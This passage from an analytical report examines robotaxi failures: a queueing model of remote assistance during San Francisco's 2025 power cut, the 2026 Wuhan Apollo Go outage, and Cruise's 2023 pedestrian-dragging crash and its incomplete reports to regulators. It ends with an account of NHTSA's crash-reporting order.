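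Then the power fails, and each car needs help after an average of five minutes' driving. A moving car now sends 12 requests an hour. If all 800 kept moving, they would send 9,600, eight times what the assistants can answer. But a car that is waiting sends no new requests, so the number of moving cars, M, falls until the requests match the answers:

12 × M = 1,200, so M = 100.

The other 700 cars stand still. Little's law, a general result about queues, gives the length of their wait. It relates the average number of customers in a stable system, L, to the rate at which they arrive, λ, and the average time each one spends there, W:

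L = λW, so W = L / λ = 700 / 1,200 hours = 35 minutes.

Each car therefore drives for an average of five minutes and then stands for 35. If all the lights fail together and the driving times vary randomly around that average, half the fleet is standing after about four minutes, so a manager who notices the problem after ten minutes is too late to prevent the jam.

Hiring more assistants helps only to a limited extent. With 20 assistants, 200 cars move while 600 stand still for 15 minutes each. Answering every request without a queue would take at least 73 assistants. Only three or four of them would be busy in an ordinary hour, so no company is likely to pay for that many all year.

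The calculation for the ordinary day went wrong because it assumed that cars run into trouble independently. The fault tree calculation made the same mistake, since one loose connector cut the power to both the computer and the display. Independent troubles partly cancel out, so daily demand becomes steadier as a fleet grows, and the company seems able to run safely with a thinner margin. When every car has the same trouble at once, nothing cancels out, and each additional car adds a request.

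Operations researchers have studied part of this problem. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models a remote-assistance centre where requests come in groups, because each time a car's automated driving disengages, the system looks ahead and prepares several jobs for the assistants. Each of those groups comes from a single car, whereas in a blackout cars across the fleet need help at the same time.

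In the actual event, Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops in 11 hours, or about 145 an hour, compared with 1,200 an hour for the model's hypothetical fleet. Fitting the model to that event would require the number of requests, the time per answer and the number of assistants working that night, and the filings contain none of these.

### Cars that block one another

The model treats each car as if it were alone on the street. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, noticed in pictures of the evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he offers several explanations, which he labels as speculation. The networks may have been down, or the cars' software may have rejected the assistants' suggestions. Waymo may also have managed the queue of requests badly, since Smith had seen companies in this industry with poor systems for sorting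 and assigning requests when there are too many.

He thinks bad queue management could cause "spiraling delays" beyond those due to the shortage of staff. Suppose three Waymo cars stand one behind another at a dark junction and an assistant answers the last car's request first. That car now has permission to cross but cannot move. By the time the road ahead clears, the permission may be out of date, and the car has to send another request. If a quarter of the answers in the invented example are wasted this way, the same staff release only 900 cars an hour instead of 1,200. Then 75 cars move, 725 stand, and the average wait grows from 35 minutes to about 48.

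The obvious improvement is to answer any car blocking an ambulance first, then the car at the front of the line. To do this, the system needs data on where the cars are relative to one another, which Smith says is difficult for a company whose software and assistants treat each car as independent.

Smith has also argued for four years that the industry's standard should set minimum requirements for the minimal risk condition, a car's stable stopped state, so that a stop in a live traffic lane would not automatically qualify. He also questions whether Waymo's cars belong at level 4 of the industry's automation scale. He thinks level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over, is arguably more accurate if a car simply pauses in traffic until somebody helps, where a human driver would not.

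### What Waymo changed and what it would not disclose

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. This suggests that nobody had been getting a timely overview of these requests. Each assistant saw a question from one car, and the people who could suspend the service apparently had no signal that hundreds of such questions had the same cause.

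Waymo can now also mark a region as having a blackout and tell the whole fleet. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, said at the March hearing that cars that meet dark traffic lights in such a region "don't even need to reach out" to an assistant (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the invented example, this is far more effective than hiring more assistants. If the cars can cross nine out of ten of the troublesome junctions without asking, each one needs help after 50 minutes instead of five. The fleet then sends at most 960 requests an hour, which ten assistants can answer.

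The change relies on a message to the fleet, which has to go out early because it travels over mobile networks that a power cut can weaken. Because the change also removes a check with a person, a car set to expect dead lights might misidentify a working signal as dead, perhaps because a lorry hides it, and cross on red. Wrong information would then have replaced late answers, and in Austin wrong information was the more dangerous failure. Waymo's cars presumably look for other evidence before they cross, but the company has not explained how much.

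The company also told the hearing that it had trained more people for the hotline and created a system to handle the most urgent problems first, according to the SFCTA. It accepted that firefighters and police should not have to move its cars. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, said that Waymo "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening".

Waymo gave the city less information than it wanted. At a state conference on 9 January, the company refused to say how many cars had stalled or to give a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the total three weeks later as a one-off. In March it still would not say how long cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity for emergencies. The SFMTA wants to know where and for how long the cars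 stopped so that it can use the information in disaster exercises, which planners often base on past events. This information would show, for example, whether cars tend to pile up near a depot that shares a street with a fire station.

San Francisco's fire and emergency departments also asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" messages directly into its software. On 20 December, the city had sent two such messages about the fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo car still blocked the street. Cooper could not commit to the request at the hearing, KQED reports. It seems the most useful of the city's requests, because it would replace a telephone call that someone has to answer with an automatic message.

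Cummings concludes more broadly that governments need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

### Congestion as a loss

Most safety analyses of automated cars start from deaths, injuries and damage, and by that measure stopping is the right response. Waymo says its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes involving serious or worse injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. Even if that figure is correct, it does not include a patient whose ambulance came 40 minutes late.

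Pimentel and Gruska (2026), in *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control Of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, count congestion itself as a loss. They presented their model at a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2026, with the San Francisco outage as the motivating case, though their slides misdate it to 22 December. They list four losses:

- congestion at a junction
- blocking emergency responders
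- crashes
- hitting pedestrians

Congestion fits Leveson and Thomas's broad definition of a loss. Once engineers list it as one, they can no longer assume that stopping is safe whenever a car is unsure, and they have to ask how long the car may stay stopped and where.

In the model, the fleet operator directs the remote operators, who advise the cars wirelessly. Traffic lights, pedestrians and other people's vehicles form a separate block, which the fleet can observe but not control. Pimentel and Gruska draw one diagram for a single car with one remote operator and another for a fleet, in which the cars also communicate with one another.

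The paper lists two unsafe control actions: the car's software may drive timidly, or a remote operator may give wrong advice, for example that a light is green when it is red. It also adds a new category, "inadequate control actions", for actions that harm traffic flow or availability. The three actions in this category are wrong advice from a remote operator about the status, nature or location of vehicles at the junction.

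The new category may not be necessary. If congestion is a loss, ordinary STPA already classes an action that leads to it as unsafe. Pimentel and Gruska also apply the category inconsistently, since they class timid driving as unsafe even though it mainly causes congestion. "Timid" is too vague for the method. An engineer could test a version that includes the context, such as "the car stays stopped at a dark junction after its turn has come and the way is clear".

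The more serious gap is that four of the five unsafe control actions are wrong advice and none is late advice, which is what happened in San Francisco. The loss scenarios do include an overloaded remote operator, along with power cuts, wireless failures, slow connections, reckless drivers and immobilised vehicles. But a loss scenario is supposed to explain an unsafe control action, and late advice is not listed as one. Checking the remote operator's advice against the four standard types of unsafe control action would have revealed the omission, since one type covers actions that come too late.

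Their second addition to STAMP, a separate feedback channel for visual monitoring, is more useful. The monitoring is either direct, through a car's cameras, or remote, when an operator watches the pictures. An analyst who draws this channel can see that it depends on the wireless network. When the network fails, the operator loses both the view of the junction and the means to send advice at once, so neither can back up the other. The analyst can also see from the diagram that if a dozen cars detect dark signals within a few minutes, combining their observations would in effect map the power cut.

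Pimentel and Gruska want fleets to anticipate failures, cope with surges and have fallback rules for when no reply arrives. They envisage cars negotiating with one another over who crosses first. This would address the jams that Smith noticed, but so far it is a proposal with no protocol or simulation.

### Fleets that stopped in 2026

The closest parallel came three months later, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when driverless taxis from the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

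In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) reports that one passenger's car stopped on an elevated ring road in the evening, and a journey of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The app showed the trip as active throughout, and nobody answered the passenger's calls. After half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report on the service's return, another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up. That passenger also rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

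Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. The Chinese commentary 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states this as fact and adds that the lost connection triggered a minimal-risk strategy, which was to stop on the spot. It also reports several rear-end collisions, though the police knew of no injuries. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu had not published a cause by September, so the lost connection is still only the probable cause.

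If this account is right, information arrived late in San Francisco and not at all in Wuhan, but the cars behaved in much the same way. Stopping on an elevated road is more dangerous, because drivers behind do not expect it and passengers cannot safely get out.

The Chinese authorities reacted more strongly than the Californian ones. They stopped issuing new robotaxi permits (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026) and resumed in some cities after a safety review (AutoTechInsight, *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*). Apollo Go stayed off Wuhan's roads for four months and returned in August, mostly to outlying districts. A draft compulsory national standard, finished in June, requires a car to handle the situation with its own equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This covers cases where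 remote assistance answers late as well as cases where it doesn't answer. The rule will achieve little if stopping in a traffic lane counts as handling the situation, which is the loophole Smith wants to close.

San Francisco had two more stoppages in 2026. After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio park (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Some ran out of charge and needed towing, and Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that these cars then blocked traffic themselves. On 18 November, Waymo paused its service after several cars caused jams on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

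Neither event depended on dead traffic lights, so the alert Waymo had built after December would have helped little. In each, a single cause affected many cars, and the company could have known about the fireworks weeks in advance. An alert for any sudden cluster of stopped cars would cover more cases than separate alerts for each kind of disaster.

A single car can also block an emergency crew when there is no surge in requests. On 1 March, about eight minutes after the first call about a mass shooting in Austin, a Waymo car stopped across a street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route, according to an emergency commander's testimony reported in The Austin Chronicle. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that a Waymo car stayed in the way of crews at a fatal gas explosion for more than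 three minutes, partly because a remote employee first asked a police officer for identification. The telephone line worked in Dallas, but the company's check on the caller added to the delay. The check is meant to stop just anyone from directing a car, but a company could verify police and fire crews before an emergency.

A CNN investigation in the same year found a wider pattern of disrupted emergency responses, according to Maxwell's summary in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026). The OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* (2026) reports that by July, NHTSA had documented several cases and demanded urgent fixes from the companies.

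Meanwhile, California let the fleet grow. Waymo had applied in January to extend its service to more of the state, including San Diego. The transport authority there objected that stalled cars could block its buses and tram tracks, citing the December power cut. In May, the utilities commission's staff asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions, and the company described its response teams and its messages to riders. The staff approved Waymo's passenger safety plan on 14 August, six weeks after the Fourth of July jam. They had no authority to act on San Diego's objection. Huneycutt (2026) explains in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* that the staff could consider only whether the plan met the commission's rules, because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for safe driving on public roads.

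## An incomplete account of a crash: Cruise, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just hit. The taxi stopped, then drove about 20 feet (six metres) with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging, but the company left it out of its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

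At Cruise's request, the law firm Quinn Emanuel read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people to establish who knew what and when, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed their findings with the California Public Utilities Commission, with much of the engineering material redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the scattered timings, so readers can follow how information about the dragging passed from the car's sensors to the regulators.

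### What the car detected

The woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the lane of the Cruise car, which had nobody aboard, and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan hit her there and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk; the Cruise car is accelerating towards it |
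| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The software loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h; the software records a side impact |
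| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest with a rear wheel on her leg |

The most harmful error concerned where the car had hit her. The software used its latest tracking data to locate the impact. Just before the collision, the lidar detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. If it had classified the impact as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop. Cruise's rules treated the supposed side impact as less severe, so the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong. With a correct map, it would probably have stayed where it was despite the first error.

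One of the car's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The dragging ended because her body resisted the car's movement, which caused a mismatch in the wheel speeds. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 30 metres while searching for a place to pull over. Stopping was the right action, but it was based on a process model that still did not include a person.

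Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. Koopman classifies the problem as a functional insufficiency, the kind of problem ISO 21448 covers.

Koopman and Exponent differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent says it might still have hit her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, and the Nissan had hit her two seconds earlier than that. On those figures, a car that braked when the Nissan hit her would have stopped well short, so Koopman has the better case. The software had tracked her for more than 30 seconds and had the data to predict the first collision, but it failed to use that information.

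### A minimal risk condition that added risk

The car moved off to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stopped state. Koopman points out that the risk in this state need not be minimal, despite the name. The car had already been stopped for about a twentieth of a second before moving off, which gave a person no time to check what was underneath it.

A line of Cruise cars clogged streets in the city's North Beach district in August 2023, and Koopman suspects that public anger over stranded robotaxis encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. That is a guess about motives, but stopping in a lane and moving out of it can both cause harm. Waymo's cars did harm in the 2025 power cut by standing in traffic lanes, but a crude version of the rule Smith wants against such stops would reproduce the Cruise crash. In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is moving off after a collision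 while a person may be under the car, and any rule about clearing the lane needs an exception for that context.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its driving systems in November 2023. It said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

### The remote staff

Within seconds of the impact, the car sent a three-second clip with sound to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona, and a live connection followed. According to notes a Cruise employee took ten days later, one assistant had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts because one assistant declined an interview and the other did not reply.

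Somebody who connected five seconds after the impact had less than four seconds to understand the scene and intervene. The information was accurate but late, because Cruise had designed the car to begin the manoeuvre without waiting for anyone. In Austin, by contrast, the Waymo car stayed stopped while it waited for an answer.

The connection to the remote staff worked once the car had stopped, and emergency crews used it to tell them to keep the car where it was. A bystander called the emergency services within two minutes, but Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had called them.

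Three minutes after the crash, the car sent a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. Cruise based its public account on that video.

### Six hours inside the company

Contractors reached the scene within 15 minutes. One who arrived later saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped, and took more than 100 photographs and videos, including some of a trail of blood. Cruise told the contractor to bring in their phone instead of posting the pictures to the usual message channel, apparently to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures went into a database at 2:23 am. More than 100 employees opened the database later that day, but it kept no record of who looked at the pictures.

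Meanwhile, the crisis team had first rated the crash as minor, then changed the rating to major two hours after the crash. It abandoned the company's written plan for such events, which one employee called "too manually intensive". It focused mostly on news stories that blamed Cruise's car and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise correctly saw that these stories were incomplete, and it had video that showed this.

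A 45-second video that included the dragging was ready at 2:14 am. Nobody knew it was ready, because the system notified staff only at 6:28 am, after it had processed all the car's data. By then Cruise's director of systems integrity had worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved on with the woman underneath, and had posted this at 3:45 am to a channel with 77 members.

The remote staff had been connected to the car during the dragging, more than six hours earlier. Koopman notes that the centre did not give their data to the crisis team, which had to find it itself, and that the published findings do not explain why. He also warns that a statement by Quinn Emanuel about which Cruise employees had seen the data is easy to misread, because the remote staff were contractors.

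More than 100 people joined a 6 am call that covered the dragging. But some of the staff who briefed officials that day learned of it "on the fly" while watching the video with those officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The vice-president for global government affairs said she had not known about the dragging before her first briefing, although her name was on the attendance list for the call. Either the information did not reach her on such a large call, or her recollection is wrong.

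At 6:45 am, senior leaders discussed whether to correct the company's public statement and decided against it. For the rest of the day, Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. They had written this account before learning that it was incomplete, but by then senior members of the team knew. The head of communications argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

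### Five conversations on 3 October

Cruise had a different plan for the authorities, in which the engineer would play the 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. While preparing for NHTSA, the deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case somebody asked about it.

| Time | Authority | What happened |
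|---|---|---|
| 10:05 am | Mayor's office | The connection was poor; an adviser reportedly noticed the car move again but did not ask about dragging |
| 10:30 am | NHTSA | The video kept freezing; at one point the engineer paused it after the impact to take questions and never resumed |
| 11:30 am | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and highway patrol | Cruise says it played the full video over a poor connection; the DMV says the footage ended at the first stop |
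| About 12:30 pm | Public Utilities Commission | A Cruise employee telephoned and did not mention the dragging; the employee recalls offering the video, and the commission's analyst swore that there was no offer |
| 3:30 pm | City transport, police and fire officials | The video played smoothly; officials asked whether the car moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes |

The last meeting came closest to testing Cruise's plan. The engineer and the video were the same as before, but this time the connection was good, and the officials saw the dragging and asked for replays. This supports the company's claim that it expected the video to show the dragging.

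However, Cruise soon had reason to know that the plan had failed elsewhere. A company lawyer wrote after the NHTSA meeting that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. After the DMV meeting, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in" to the movement, according to the programmer Luu's notes on the investigation. Other employees recalled hearing that a colleague felt lucky the DMV had not asked about it, and nobody called the DMV to explain.

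It remains unclear which video the DMV saw. The agenda for the meeting linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman, and one Cruise employee who attended agrees with the DMV that the full video was not shown. Most of the other Cruise employees there remember seeing the full video, and an examination of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thinks it more likely that the full video was shown, but adds that the question is beside the point because Cruise should have described the dragging aloud.

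On 10 October the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras. Three days later, Cruise played the DMV a nine-minute compilation from six cameras, without the low front views that showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video the same day.

### The written reports

Cruise's first written report to NHTSA omitted the dragging, which a failed connection during a meeting cannot explain. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash, in an initial report and in later updates. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report on 3 October, and the deputy general counsel and a communications director gave the required approval. Their colleagues changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her and deleted a remark that the car was undamaged, but nobody discussed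 adding the dragging.

The ten-day report was wrong for a more ordinary reason, which was that the paralegal misunderstood a colleague's reply. The paralegal had asked colleagues whether there were any updates and, in particular, any news of the pedestrian. This combined two questions in one, as the question to the remote assistant in Austin had. One colleague replied, "Unfortunately no", meaning that there was no news of the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal took this as the answer to both questions and told NHTSA that there were no updates.

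Cruise mentioned the dragging only in its 30-day report in early November, after GM urged it to. Even then, one of Cruise's lawyers argued that the report did not need to mention the dragging because the upcoming recall notice would.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 pm on 3 October and showed it to city officials two hours later. A company that wanted to hide the dragging from the DMV would probably not have shown it to agencies that might tell the DMV, which is how the DMV found out.

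This finding does not settle the question of intent. Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators, and its clients were the companies under suspicion. Smith (2024) points out that GM was one of these clients, and that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. When Cruise published the findings, it said the conclusion about intent applied to the oral briefings of 3 October, which leaves out the written reports.

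In November 2024, Cruise agreed to resolve a federal criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false written record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that the company admitted the charge and accepted responsibility. Cruise did so in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors do not take a charge to trial as long as the company keeps to agreed terms.

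The two findings can be partly reconciled, since a company can brief officials clumsily and later file a deliberately false report. But some conflict remains, because Quinn Emanuel also examined the reports and did not find intent there either. Cruise made its admission to avoid a trial, so it is not equivalent to a verdict. Still, a company whose documents clearly showed an innocent mistake would have had little reason to admit intent.

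Cruise probably had no plan on the morning of 3 October to conceal the dragging. By early afternoon, though, some of its staff knew that regulators had missed it, and they let the misunderstanding stand. The deputy general counsel knew of the misunderstanding when the first written report went out.

The regulators were less concerned with motive. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 because of how the car had behaved and because Cruise had omitted information, which made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe. The utilities commission accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days and then misleading the public by claiming to have shared it proactively. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, NHTSA held that the reports had omitted material information, while Cruise maintained that it had conducted a reasonable, good-faith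 review.

### Penalties and the end of the service

In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and submit a plan to improve its crash reporting, Fortune (2024) reports. According to NHTSA's consent order, Cruise had also amended four earlier reports to add missing details about its driving system, so it had left out information about other crashes too. The order requires quarterly meetings for two years, which NHTSA can extend for a third year, according to Motor Authority (2024).

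The federal criminal fine was $500,000. Under the three-year agreement, Cruise must also cooperate with investigators and send prosecutors annual reports, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. Cruise settled with the utilities commission for $112,500 after first offering $75,000.

These sums come to about $2.1 million, a minor expense for a subsidiary of GM. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. The company halted driverless operations everywhere and cut nearly a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive resigned, and 11 employees involved in the briefings left. Cruise later resumed testing in Arizona, but in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

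Koopman argues that Cruise had to shut down its service mainly because of how it handled the crash, more than because of the crash itself. That is plausible, but the DMV also objected to how the car had behaved, and it could not judge that behavior properly until it had the full video. The concealment and the defect are therefore hard to separate as causes of the suspension.

### Lost and withheld information

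The table sorts the failures by form and by apparent main reason. Some entries are debatable.

| Link | Failure | Form | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking to collision software | The software recorded a frontal impact as a side impact | Wrong | Technical |
| Map to driving software | The lane edge was in the wrong place | Wrong | Technical |
| Side camera to driving software | The legs were in view but never classified | Not taken in | Technical |
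| Car to remote staff | They connected after the car had moved off | Late | Design choice |
| Remote staff and contractors to crisis team | Nobody passed on what they had seen | Late | Organisation |
| Crisis team to people giving briefings | Some went in without knowing | Absent | Organisation |
| Cruise to NHTSA and the DMV, in meetings | The video failed and nobody described the dragging | Absent | Technical, then choice |
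| Cruise to NHTSA, in writing | Two reports omitted the dragging | Absent | Choice in the first, organisation in the second |
| Cruise to the press | Staff repeated a statement that senior colleagues knew was false | Wrong | Choice |

Lost and withheld information look the same to a regulator, because neither arrives. Information is withheld rather than lost when someone on the sending side knows it, knows or suspects that the other party lacks it, and has a working channel but does not use it. Cruise's failure to correct its account to the DMV on the afternoon of 3 October meets that description, but the ten-day report does not, at least as far as the paralegal is concerned.

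The remedies also differ. A second internet connection would have helped the engineer, but it would not make a reluctant lawyer raise the subject. To counter withholding, a regulator needs a source that the company does not control, or a right to raw data that leaves the company little choice about what to hand over. The DMV used both. It heard about the dragging from another agency, and its 10 October request specified the cameras and the exact period it wanted.

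An analyst can find this kind of gap with STPA. A search for the causes of a bad permit decision leads to missing feedback from the company, as with the invented fleet that failed to yield in heavy rain. Because STPA is a worst-case method, the analyst does not have to estimate how honest the company is.

The method is less useful for explaining why the company omitted information. Leveson and Thomas's account of missing feedback fits sensors well, since a sensor does not become less reliable when a reading would embarrass its owner. A company's reports, however, may be least complete after the worst crashes, when the regulator needs them most. An analyst who treats the omission as an ordinary lost message will recommend a better channel and overlook the possibility that the company had a reason to withhold the information.

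It helps to analyse the people inside the company as controllers with their own goals. The paralegal had a faulty process model because nobody had mentioned the dragging. The deputy general counsel had an accurate process model but followed a faulty decision rule, which was to show the video and answer questions but volunteer nothing. In the handbook's terms, this is an inadequate control algorithm, so STPA can cover deliberate omission without a new category. In practice, an analyst on the company's payroll may be reluctant to write down that their colleagues might conceal a crash.

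### Koopman's safety lessons

The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers a confident prediction a poor reason to accelerate towards a pedestrian, and he thinks accelerating may have broken California's traffic law. He also advises that cars treat a crash in the next lane as a danger to themselves and, after any collision, stay still until they have located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath.

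Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, adds that the car could have waited for remote confirmation before it moved. Remote staff can be late, as in the San Francisco power cut, or wrong, as in Austin. Delay matters little here, since a car that has just hit somebody should stay still anyway. A wrong answer is the greater danger, because few cameras show what is under a car. Remote staff should therefore need positive evidence that nobody is there before letting the car move, not just a view in which nobody is visible.

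He also thinks that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A safety driver may not notice a pedestrian in time, as happened in Tempe, but can still feel the car run over her. Exponent accepts that an alert driver would have investigated before driving on.

Koopman recommends that the company's remote staff call the emergency services whenever they suspect an injury, and that its crisis plan specify who tells whom what. Koopman also recommends that staff log these messages, preserve the evidence and practise the plan. A former industry executive told Luu that organisations become good at handling incidents by dealing with many small ones, but become bad at it if they can cover those up. Koopman would also have grounded the fleet. Cruise's engineers raised that possibility at 12:40 pm on 3 October, but the chief executive called the crash an "edge case" and kept the cars running.

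When outsiders have a false picture, he advises telling them at once that a correction is coming and then telling them everything. He suggests putting a communications specialist with no stake in the company's version of events in charge of this. Quinn Emanuel proposed that a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer approve every crash report. A lawyer had already approved Cruise's first report, so approval by the safety officer or engineer is probably the more useful requirement.

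## What regulators know about automated vehicles

Cruise sent NHTSA the reports that left out the dragging under a federal order on crash reporting. That order is the main way American regulators learn what automated vehicles do on public roads. AAMVA, the association of state and Canadian motor vehicle administrators, calls it the "primary structured mechanism" for timely, mandatory incident data. An analyst can assess this reporting like a sensor, by asking what it detects, how quickly, and what it misses.

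### The Standing General Order

Before 2021, NHTSA relied on an early-warning system that was poorly suited to automation. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that manufacturers reported only quarterly, had to report a death only if someone was already alleging a defect, and did not identify vehicles with automated features in their reports. The Standing General Order added direct reporting duties for named companies. In 2026 it named 106 carmakers, software developers and fleet operators, but private owners have no duty to report.

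The order covers automated driving systems and level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which the driver must supervise. A company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The window is that long because drivers often take over just before an impact, or are confused about which mode the car is in.

| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
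|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
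| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines notice so broadly that a newspaper article, a lawsuit or an unverified complaint counts. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

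### What the 2025 amendment changed

The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. Under the previous one, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and they had to send an update ten days later. In Cruise's ten-day update, its paralegal mistakenly told NHTSA there was nothing new. Companies now have to send an update only when they learn something materially new.

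NHTSA gives sensible reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often didn't start for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a notable crash. The amendment ended the requirement for several companies to file duplicate reports, and for companies to report many minor collisions and level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed. NHTSA estimates that the paperwork fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

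One of the cuts, ending the monthly report, looks like a mistake. Companies used to file it even if they had no crashes, and now a company with no crashes files nothing. Engineers often make a device send a regular "heartbeat" signal so that a missing signal reveals a fault. Without the monthly report, NHTSA can't tell a company that has had no crashes from one whose crash-detection software has broken down.

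The order runs until April 2028. Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information, and in May 2026 NHTSA asked for another three years of approval. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the 14 comments the agency received. Most supported the order but asked for changes. NHTSA made none, and declined to require companies to report mileage or near-misses or to require independent verification. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and expects about 9,100 new crash reports a year in the meantime.

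### Crashes and incidents that never reach NHTSA

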